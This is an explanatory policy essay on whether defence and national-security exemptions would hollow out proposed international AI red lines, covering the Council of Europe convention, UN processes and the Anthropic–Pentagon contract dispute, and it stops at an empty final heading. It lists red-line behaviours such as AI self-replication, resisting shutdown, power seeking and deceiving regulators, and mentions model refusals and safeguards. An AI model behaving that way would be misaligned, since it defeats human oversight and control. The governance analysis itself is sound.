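# Defence and national-security exemptions from international AI red lines

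## What are AI red lines, and what counts as a defence exemption?

International AI red lines are proposed bans on AI uses and behaviours that their supporters consider too dangerous to permit. The bans most commonly proposed cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack agents that nobody controls, weapons that kill without human control, and systems that copy or improve themselves unsupervised. Governments may ask for a defence exemption because their armed forces and intelligence services do some of these things or want to. Such an exemption is any rule or wording that excludes defence or national-security activity from a ban.

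The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Predicting the Unknown* (2022) describes a mild case of the conflict. The agency, part of the US military, works on protecting troops from chemical and biological weapons. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin were trying to "vaccinate" people against nerve agents, which required compounds that closely resemble them. The agency worried that these compounds might be just as poisonous as nerve agents. A contractor ran the four chemical structures through a prediction tool called CLEARR, which yielded more than 70 pages of computer-modelled estimates in less than 48 hours. The estimates suggested that the compounds were a hundred to a thousand times less toxic than traditional nerve agents.

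Software that can pick out harmless molecules can also pick out deadly ones, even if it isn't part of a weapons programme. This makes it dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protective and offensive ends. Suppose a defence laboratory asks a current AI model to propose nerve agents that no treaty list names, so that its chemists can prepare antidotes before an enemy makes the poison. The laboratory has a decent reason, but one of the best-known proposed red lines would forbid deploying AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction, which is exactly the help the laboratory wants.

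Companies already make such decisions on their own. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that the most advanced AI should give defenders an advantage, through controlled access for vetted partners. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, reported that the company was opening its restricted life-sciences model to selected US government and allied partners with public-health and biodefence missions. A treaty could also make access depend on who is asking, or it could refuse everyone.

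### What the proposals forbid

The main source for the idea is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal that campaigners launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, among them Nobel laureates and former heads of state. In the FAQ on its website, the Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The FAQ also gives examples, and six of them concern weapons or autonomy:

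- no delegation of nuclear launch authority, or of critical command-and-control decisions, to AI;
- no deployment or use of weapons that kill a person without meaningful human control and clear human accountability;
- no "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure;
- no deployment of AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions;
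- no development or deployment of AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization";
- no development of AI that people cannot terminate immediately if they lose meaningful control of it.

Meaningful human control is a contested standard that roughly requires a person to understand, decide on and be accountable for a use of force. The bans on self-replicating AI and on AI that people cannot shut down are loss-of-control red lines. The organisers' other examples, such as mass surveillance and the impersonation of humans, matter less for defence.

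Much of this comes from an older document, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS brought scientists and policy experts together in Beijing in March 2024, and 24 of them signed the statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, Fu Ying. The statement has five red lines: against autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with designing weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and deception of an AI system's designers or regulators.

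No government has agreed to any of this wording as a treaty, and the wording of any exemptions is also still open. The Global Call's organisers stress that they endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, which helps to run the campaign, lists legally precise treaty language and verification methods among the work still to do. Political agreement is no further along. On 23 November 2026, when barely five weeks of the Global Call's own timetable remained, the UN Secretary-General asked states to develop a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two months earlier, President Trump had used his speech to the General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling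 AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### The room that drafts already leave for states

Read literally, "under any circumstances" rules out exemptions. At least one draft treaty is that strict. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would commit each party not to develop or deploy superintelligent AI "by any means". The article binds the state itself first, then addresses anyone else within the state's borders.

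Most proposed lines are looser, often by a word or two. If the Global Call's line on cyberattacks prohibits only *uncontrolled* release, a military command that keeps its attack agent under control has a good argument that it is not in breach. The FAQ makes that argument less clear, but doesn't settle it, by listing fully autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure among the things covered "at minimum". The older IDAIS text has no such gap, since it holds that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously, whoever owns it.

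Similarly, a ban on AI that copies itself "without explicit human authorization" would still allow a general to authorise the copying. IDAIS asked for human approval *and assistance*, which is harder to satisfy through authorisation alone.

Red lines on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons tend to be qualified by who the user is. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025. It describes the danger as AI help for "both state and non-state actors", but its red line only forbids instructions that could assist "malicious actors", a term no government applies to itself. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group of experts that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, uses the same phrase in its red line on weapons of mass destruction. Its ban on AI that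 physically harms people has a possible exception for "regulated military applications" that comply with the laws of war. Yet the same experts say good red lines should be universal, applying consistently across contexts and places. Another essay, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, calls red lines "non-negotiable" and says AI systems should refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. But it then explains this as never giving such help to an "unauthorised user", which presumably means that some users could be authorised.

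The phrase about human authorisation is aimed at runaway software, and "malicious actors" at terrorists, so neither is a deliberate loophole for defence ministries. The drafting is also difficult because, as the World Economic Forum's experts acknowledge, what counts as advice on a weapon of mass destruction depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. Removing the qualifier might extend the ban to the Texas researchers, while keeping it may mean that a defence ministry needs no separate exemption.

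The Global Call's red line on weapons of mass destruction does not limit which users it applies to. Read literally, it covers a nuclear-armed state's use of AI to design its own warheads. Those states seem very unlikely to sign it in that form.

How an exemption would work also depends on whether the ban covers a use or a behaviour. A ban on a use constrains people, so an exemption only has to name who is exempt. A ban on a behaviour constrains the system's design, and the essay on "non-negotiable" lines argues that the system should stay within them even under explicit instruction. Exempting an army from that kind of ban means building a second version of the system without the safeguard and keeping that version secure. Existing rules mostly ban uses, which makes exemptions easier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*,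 found almost four prohibitions on how people use AI for every one on what the AI is capable of.

### The forms an exemption takes

Negotiators who want to free defence work from a ban have several tools:

- A *scope exclusion* places a whole field outside the law or treaty. The EU's AI Act leaves out military AI, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) connects to member states' sovereign right to ensure their own security.
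- A *permitted-purpose clause* allows an otherwise banned item or activity for named purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states work with limited amounts of toxic agents to develop protection against them.
- A *narrow definition* describes the banned thing so that military uses fall outside it. If "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that no human supervises at all, a drone with one bored operator watching a screen is legal.
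- A *waiver* lets an official set the prohibition aside in a particular case. A defence minister might sign an order allowing one unit to run a self-copying cyber agent for one operation.
- A *right to withdraw* lets a state leave the ban altogether. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this if the state discloses the extraordinary events that led it to go.

A state can withdraw from an agreement for reasons unrelated to defence, but in practice the reason is likely to be security, so a withdrawal clause works as an exemption that the state can use later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members would need time to stay ahead of an outsider who started one. This notice period is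 fairly short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. Unlike a waiver, which can be kept secret, withdrawal happens in public, and other states can contest it. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Any of these tools gives a state far more latitude if it is *self-judging*, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether the conditions are met, with no outside review. A rule that allows an activity "for protective purposes", for example, constrains a state much less if inspectors cannot question the claim.

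### When an exemption hollows out a ban

Many laws have exceptions, and most of them still work. A ban is hollowed out when it loses its practical effect because most of the conduct it targets is exempt, impossible to check or easily relabelled. Three questions help to tell whether this has happened.

1. How much of the targeted conduct is exempt?
2. Can anyone outside the exempt programme check what it does?
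3. Can people divert or spread what the programme builds?

How much a defence exemption weakens a ban depends on whom the ban is meant to stop. Only states can delegate nuclear launch authority to AI, so a defence exemption from a red line against doing so would leave nothing for it to cover. If a ban on AI help with nerve agents is aimed at amateurs and terrorists, exempting a handful of government laboratories would weaken it only slightly, but if it is also aimed at state weapons programmes, the same exemption would free some of the most capable offenders. People who disagree about an exemption may really be disagreeing about whom the ban should stop.

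Checking would be hard even in the Texas case, because a request to estimate a molecule's toxicity looks the same whether the aim is to make an antidote or a chemical shell. The agency prudently discussed information and operational security with the researchers, but such secrecy also keeps inspectors out. Autonomous weapons are hard to check too. Participants in the session that The Future Society summarised doubted that anyone could verify whether the human in charge was making a decision or approving the machine's output without scrutiny.

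AI models carry a greater risk of diversion and spread than a weapons stockpile. A thief has to carry nerve agent out of the building, and the owner can count what remains, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. If a laboratory trains a model to propose new nerve agents for defensive research, anyone who steals a copy can use it to do the same. Even a very narrow exemption, used honestly, could therefore do great damage.

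### Two separate claims

Pessimists about red lines tend to conflate the claim that states will insist on exemptions for defence and national security with the claim that these exemptions would make the bans largely ineffective.

Some expert opinion supports the claim that states will insist on exemptions. The London session included "National Security Exemptions" among the hurdles to loss-of-control red lines. Participants expected governments and AI companies to argue that superficial human oversight was enough because winning the race against China was in everyone's interest. Finke gives a more general reason, which is that states are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty. These are predictions, though, and at least one fact counts against them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines points out that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in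 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a restraint that applies to the armed forces themselves. However, the agreement may have required little sacrifice if neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI anyway. Separately, a government that rejects international control of AI outright, as Trump did in his speech, is not asking for an exemption.

Participants in London warned that "carve-outs, loopholes" and private-sector influence could dilute international rules once countries put them into national law. A commentator in SecurityWeek read the Council of Europe's AI convention as protecting people from their own government "unless through the national security exemption". Whether exemptions would seriously weaken the bans depends on how much conduct they exclude, which neither source measures.

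Exemptions defeat a red line only if states insist on an exemption to it and that exemption would make it ineffective. One condition can hold without the other. States might insist on an exemption for antidote research and get it, while the ban still stopped terrorists about as well as before. They might also accept a ban on self-replicating AI without exemptions because they fear it too, even if an exemption would have made the ban ineffective. Whether both conditions hold may therefore differ between nerve agents and cyberattacks.

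## Do governments insist on keeping defence outside AI rules?

Mostly they do. The best evidence is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, which excludes national defence altogether and is optional for national security. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The roughly two years of talks also included the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Covering security services in this treaty would have been fairly easy, because most of the governments taking part were like-minded democracies and the text sets out broad principles, such as privacy and accountability, with no list of banned uses.

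### What the treaty exempts

The national-security and defence exemptions are both in Article 3 of the text published by the Council of Europe (2024). A state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests. The defence exemption reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

The treaty exempts both national security and defence, but on different terms. The national-security exemption is optional, so a government could still apply the treaty to its intelligence service. Activities exempted on this ground must also comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. The defence exemption applies automatically and has no conditions.

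The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), which is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation, says the national-security exemption covers an activity no matter who carries it out, including a private contractor working for an intelligence service. But the exemption applies only as far as the activity protects national security. If a security service uses a face-recognition system to look for foreign spies and the police use the same system to look for burglars, only the search for spies is exempt, because the treaty still covers ordinary law enforcement and any use of a dual-use system that doesn't protect national security. The drafters took the defence exemption from the Council of Europe's own Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. The report adds that international law still applies to military AI.

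Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security clause a "blanket exemption". This is a little harsh, since the rule on dual-use systems should stop a government from exempting a police tool just because intelligence agencies also use it. But the condition about international law adds little, because it only repeats obligations that states already have, and those differ from state to state. CINGO, a body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, pointed this out during the talks. European members answer to the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, but the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel do not, as CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) noted.

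Article 3 also gives nobody the job of checking whether a government's appeal to national security is genuine. The treaty's members review how it is working at a regular meeting, the Conference of the Parties, but the EU does not want national security raised there. In a text on the EU's position at those meetings, the Council of the European Union, where member governments sit, wrote that the European Commission should respect the exclusion of national security. The exemption therefore does badly on two of the three tests from the previous section, how much conduct it exempts and whether outsiders can check. It does better on spread, at least on paper, because the treaty covers a system again when someone puts it to civilian use.

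The treaty is not yet in force. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no other ratifications as of October. To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. The EU, Norway and Ukraine have filed declarations about how they will apply the treaty to private companies, but none of them offers to apply it to national security.

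### Who asked for the exemption

According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the negotiations for the Global Public Policy Institute, the European side insisted on the national-security exemption. Officials from the United States, the largest military power taking part, argued for keeping national security within scope.

EU governments were negotiating their own AI Act at the same time, and had argued there that security, intelligence and defence must stay outside EU rules. They gave the Commission, which negotiated the convention for all of them, no mandate to include national security. Biden administration officials wanted it included. They reasoned that any government could eventually join the convention, and that a state that disrespects human rights, such as China, would then have to accept limits on its security services to do so. They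 also thought democracies should not exempt themselves from the standards they were setting. The Americans gave way when the Europeans refused to change their position.

Hoxtell's account of the American position rests on interviews, and officials may overstate how principled they were. The American argument was also partly strategic, since it would have set a standard China had to meet to join. The United States did not oppose exemptions in general. With support from Canada, Japan and Britain, it refused binding duties for private companies, and the final text lets each state decide how far to apply the treaty to the private sector. Each side got an exemption for what it found hardest to bind, which was technology companies for the United States and security services for EU members.

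Civil-society groups warned that the exemption could become cover for abuses, and Hoxtell credits them with the condition about international law. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly proposed limiting states' ability to restrict the treaty on security grounds. The governments adopted the treaty in May 2024 with the exemption still in it.

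### Separate tracks at the United Nations

At the UN, governments have kept defence out of general AI governance by giving it a separate process. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who report on evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that both mandates cover only non-military AI. The Assembly adopted the terms without a vote, which suggests that few governments minded this limit. The United States rejected the Dialogue a month later, but on the grounds that central control would stifle innovation and help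 authoritarian governments.

This matters for red lines because the Dialogue would otherwise be a natural place to develop them. Its meetings were due to begin in Geneva in July 2026, and its agenda includes safe AI systems and human oversight. A red line developed there would probably exclude armed forces even if no government asked for an exemption. The scientific panel has a similar limit. It can presumably study whether a commercial model would help an amateur make a pathogen, but not what an army does with the same model.

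Governments do discuss military AI elsewhere in the UN. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on it by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. It set up informal exchanges in Geneva, which states scheduled for three days in June 2026. Many governments may not have much to say yet. When the Secretary-General asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, 31 states replied, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues describe many of these conversations as exploratory, focused on agreeing on terms and identifying concerns.

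There is a decent case for handling defence separately. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade on autonomous weapons, and specialists may write better military rules than a general forum would. But a hospital and an army can use the same model, and no UN body is responsible for examining both uses.

China's position is harder to establish. According to Bruun and colleagues, its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 deals mostly with international cooperation and building other countries' capacity. China did not vote against the resolution on military AI or abstain on it, but it did abstain on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons. It took no part in the Council of Europe talks, so they don't show what it would demand in a binding treaty.

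### Rules that governments write for themselves

Governments that exempt defence from a general AI law may still regulate it separately. Cheverton (2025) reports in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, that the United States has separate regulations for defence and national security, with different frameworks for different agencies. A 2024 framework for AI in national security set out prohibited uses and waivers. A US administration was therefore willing to ban some uses of AI by its own security agencies, as long as it wrote the ban and kept some power to waive requirements.

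The next government can withdraw such domestic rules, as President Trump did when he rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which mostly governed federal agencies. Domestic rules also give other countries nothing to rely on. China's military, for example, has little reason to hold back because of an American policy that Washington can change without notice.

Experts who met in London as part of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law, listed national-security exemptions as one of six hurdles to loss-of-control red lines. They came from 16 countries and included people from government, AI safety institutes and leading AI companies. The exemptions they had in mind were less formal than a clause like Article 3. A government can get an exemption through a narrow definition, without negotiating one, by passing off superficial oversight as human control.

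Participants' worries differed from one red line to another. On autonomous weapons, The Future Society's summary mentions the fear that a country which limits itself will fall behind. On critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the worry is that governments may not want to restrict their own AI if they think this would make the country poorer. These are informed guesses from a private meeting, and the summary does not record how many participants shared each one. They do fit what happened in the Council of Europe talks, where governments protected their companies as well as their intelligence agencies.

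### Do the reasons hold up?

Four reasons for keeping defence out come up repeatedly: legal competence, secrecy, the fear that rivals will cheat and the need to study threats.

Legal competence, the authority to make rules on a subject, explains much of what happened in Europe. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, so the Commission could hardly have signed away powers over it. But member governments could have accepted limits in their own names, as they did in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention lets them restrict certain rights for national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Its court gives governments some latitude but no blanket exceptions. CINGO wanted the AI treaty either to take the same approach or to leave national security unmentioned,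 so that courts could balance security against rights.

That approach would not suit every red line. A court can judge whether a wiretap was proportionate, but it is hard to see how releasing self-copying software could be. The legal argument, however, is mainly about who negotiates and where. The Council of Europe's Statute restricts the Council of Europe, and the EU treaty restricts the Commission. Neither would restrict states negotiating a red-lines treaty for themselves at the UN, so Article 3 is a weaker precedent than it looks.

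Secrecy is a good reason to exempt security agencies from some duties. The Council of Europe's treaty requires that people receive notice when they are dealing with an AI system and can challenge its decisions, and an intelligence service can't reasonably notify its targets. Cheverton points out that even a public register that left out military systems might list the commercial models they are built on, which could help an enemy who got into the register. But these are all duties to disclose something, and an army can obey a ban on self-copying AI without disclosing anything. Secrecy becomes a difficulty when other states ask for proof of compliance. That is a reason to negotiate special inspection rules, but it doesn't justify exempting the army from the ban.

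The fear of cheating deserves more weight. China, Russia and India were absent from the Council of Europe talks, so limits on security uses would have bound only one side of the main rivalries. But an exemption is an odd remedy for cheating, because it lets a rival do openly what it would otherwise have had to hide. A government worried about cheating should want inspections or a quick way out of the treaty. It should prefer an exemption only if it expects to gain more from its own freedom than it loses from its rival's, or if it thinks the rival would cheat undetected anyway. Both are plausible for some weapons, but the freedom to build AI that people cannot shut down is much less obviously worth having. Biden administration officials had the same rival in mind and concluded that the treaty should cover security services.

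Governments also have a real need to study threats, as the American search for protection against nerve agents showed, but this requires a much narrower exemption than Article 3 grants. The Council of Europe's treaty separately exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption does not distinguish between military and civilian laboratories. A red-lines treaty could permit research on similar terms and still forbid armies to use the results as weapons.

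Research exemptions have their own risks. During the negotiations, civil-society groups objected that excluding early research would let developers build harmful systems without scrutiny. This objection is stronger for AI that might escape control during testing. Governments may also want to do more than study threats. The Future Society's summary lists the "strategic value of offensive CBRN capabilities" among the reasons states may be unwilling to restrain themselves, and permission to make antidotes would not satisfy a government with that motive.

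### Exemptions that leak

Cheverton argues that an exemption often won't free the armed forces from a rule, because its boundary is "porous" when civilians and soldiers use the same technology. Armies buy much of their AI from companies that must follow civilian law, so a law that changes how those companies build general-purpose models also changes what armies can buy. Restrictions on police surveillance can shrink the market for similar intelligence tools and raise their price, while privacy and copyright law can limit the data available for training. Courts may also apply ordinary liability law to defence systems outside military operations.

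Cheverton wants to persuade defence officials to join debates about civilian AI law, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper. It describes possible effects without measuring them, so their size is uncertain, but the basic mechanism is hard to dispute. The EU itself has begun to blur the boundary between civilian and military AI. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 includes defence among 11 flagship sectors for adopting AI, although the AI Act excludes military uses.

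Red lines for civilian AI could also limit military use. If a ban led companies to build every model so that it refused to help with nerve agents, an army that bought an ordinary commercial model would get one that refused too. The military exemption would then do less damage than its wording suggests. But the army would presumably notice and ask for a version without the safeguard, and the supplier would then need an exemption as well. The Council of Europe's treaty already provides one for national security, because its exemption depends on the activity rather than the type of organisation.

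### Limits that states accepted anyway

Governments do not always insist on keeping defence outside AI rules. In 2024, the American and Chinese leaders made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed by consensus that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. The United States led a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI in 2023.

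None of these is a binding ban, and governments accept limits more easily when nobody can enforce them. But they sometimes reject non-binding texts too. Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, citing concerns about national security and "global governance", although the declaration was mostly about access, sustainability and jobs. Some commentators suspected that Britain's real reason was to follow the United States, which had also refused.

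The three accepted limits were all written for military use from the start. Governments have been much less willing to let a general AI rule extend to their armed forces. The campaigners' red line against delegating nuclear launch authority to AI is also written for military use, so it may be easier to agree without an exemption than a general ban on self-replicating AI that also binds the armed forces.

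## What happens when an AI company refuses the military an exemption?

In the best-documented case, the US government tried to cut the company off from all federal business. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by labelling Anthropic a national-security risk, and two courts have since reached opposite results in Anthropic's challenges. The dispute is rare direct evidence of how a major military power reacts when an outsider tries to ban some of its uses of AI, although it concerns a supplier's contract terms rather than a treaty.

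### What Anthropic had already allowed

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the contract, setting out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help build AI into its work.

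Anthropic treated the government differently from its other customers. Its usage policy for Pentagon work, which set out what its models could be used for, had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example. Anthropic also supplied the government with a separate set of models, Claude Gov. The safeguards on commercial Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while those on Claude Gov only record a risk score that Anthropic cannot see.

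In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, had no such arrangement, and the commercial model it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Exceptions for government customers were therefore fairly routine before the dispute began.

The two bans that Anthropic kept were narrow. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so the ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and his main objection was that current AI was too unreliable to run them. Anthropic therefore left room to lift its weapons ban once the technology improved, whereas campaigners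 for red lines want bans that hold under any circumstances.

Anthropic also could not check whether the Pentagon was keeping to the bans. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also built safeguards for both bans into its models, but Judge Lin found that the limits on military work were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military typed into Claude. The Pentagon could probably have broken the terms unnoticed, which suggests the dispute was at least as much about authority as about any planned use.

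### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement originally included both bans. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment of Claude, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that made the model available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the other restrictions but kept the two bans.

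Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. This arrangement would have given the company the power to grant waivers. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other say in operations, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. Still, officers would understandably not want to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation.

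On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, ordering officials to include "any lawful use" language. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but insisted that no supplier would hold a veto over his department.

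Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

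Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter of designation, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael also emailed him about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

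### What "lawful" leaves open

The two sides were closer on substance than their language suggests. DW quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the military had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance is illegal. He also denied that the military wanted autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If mass surveillance is illegal, a contract limited to lawful uses already excludes it, so Anthropic's ban on it looks redundant.

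Amodei replied that some of what he feared is legal. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of every person in the population. A lawful-use clause would allow this as long as the purchases remained legal. Such a clause also gives a supplier no say when the law changes. It may not cover limits that exist only in Pentagon policy, such as those on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies.

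Other companies were more willing. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Under Hegseth's January order, that contract, like any other for AI services, would have to include the lawful-use wording. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei, who runs a competitor, dismissed it as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, and later apologised for the message's tone. A technical safeguard can in principle stop a forbidden use as it happens, which Anthropic's contract terms could not, but whether it does depends on who decides what it blocks.

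Some employees of these companies wanted firmer limits. Fortune reported that more than 100 Google workers asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar restrictions on military use of its Gemini models. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's court records for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

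Lawful-use contracts could also support red lines. If the United States joined a treaty against some use of AI, and Congress wrote the ban into American law without exempting the military, every such contract would automatically exclude that use because it would no longer be lawful. Congress could do the same for bulk surveillance or autonomous weapons without a treaty. But a law that exempted defence would leave these contracts unchanged, and a law with a waiver would leave the decision to whichever official could grant it. The wording of a legal exemption matters more once suppliers have given up their own limits.

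### How the courts split

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions under it.

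Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic under section 3252 on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law allows. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo by Michael. Officials first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but they backed away from this once it was clear the company has no access to a model after deployment. Judge Lin also cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April, which would be odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage.

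She did not, however, rule that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms. Neither side disputed that it could choose another supplier.

The appeals court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation during the case, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a product can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

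On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

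They were also less troubled than Judge Lin by the government's evidence. Michael had cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Judge Lin noted that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

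Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law targets deliberate and deceptive subversion and does not cover a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or be designated a threat.

The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they apply different statutes and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. The rulings do conflict on free speech, because the appeals judges concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

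On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

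A company cannot hold the military to a red line by contract if the military is free to buy elsewhere. Under the September ruling, a company that refuses also risks losing much more than the contract, which gives the next supplier a strong reason to sign. According to evidence the government did not rebut in the California case, Anthropic would probably lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if all the measures took effect.

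### What the dispute says about a treaty

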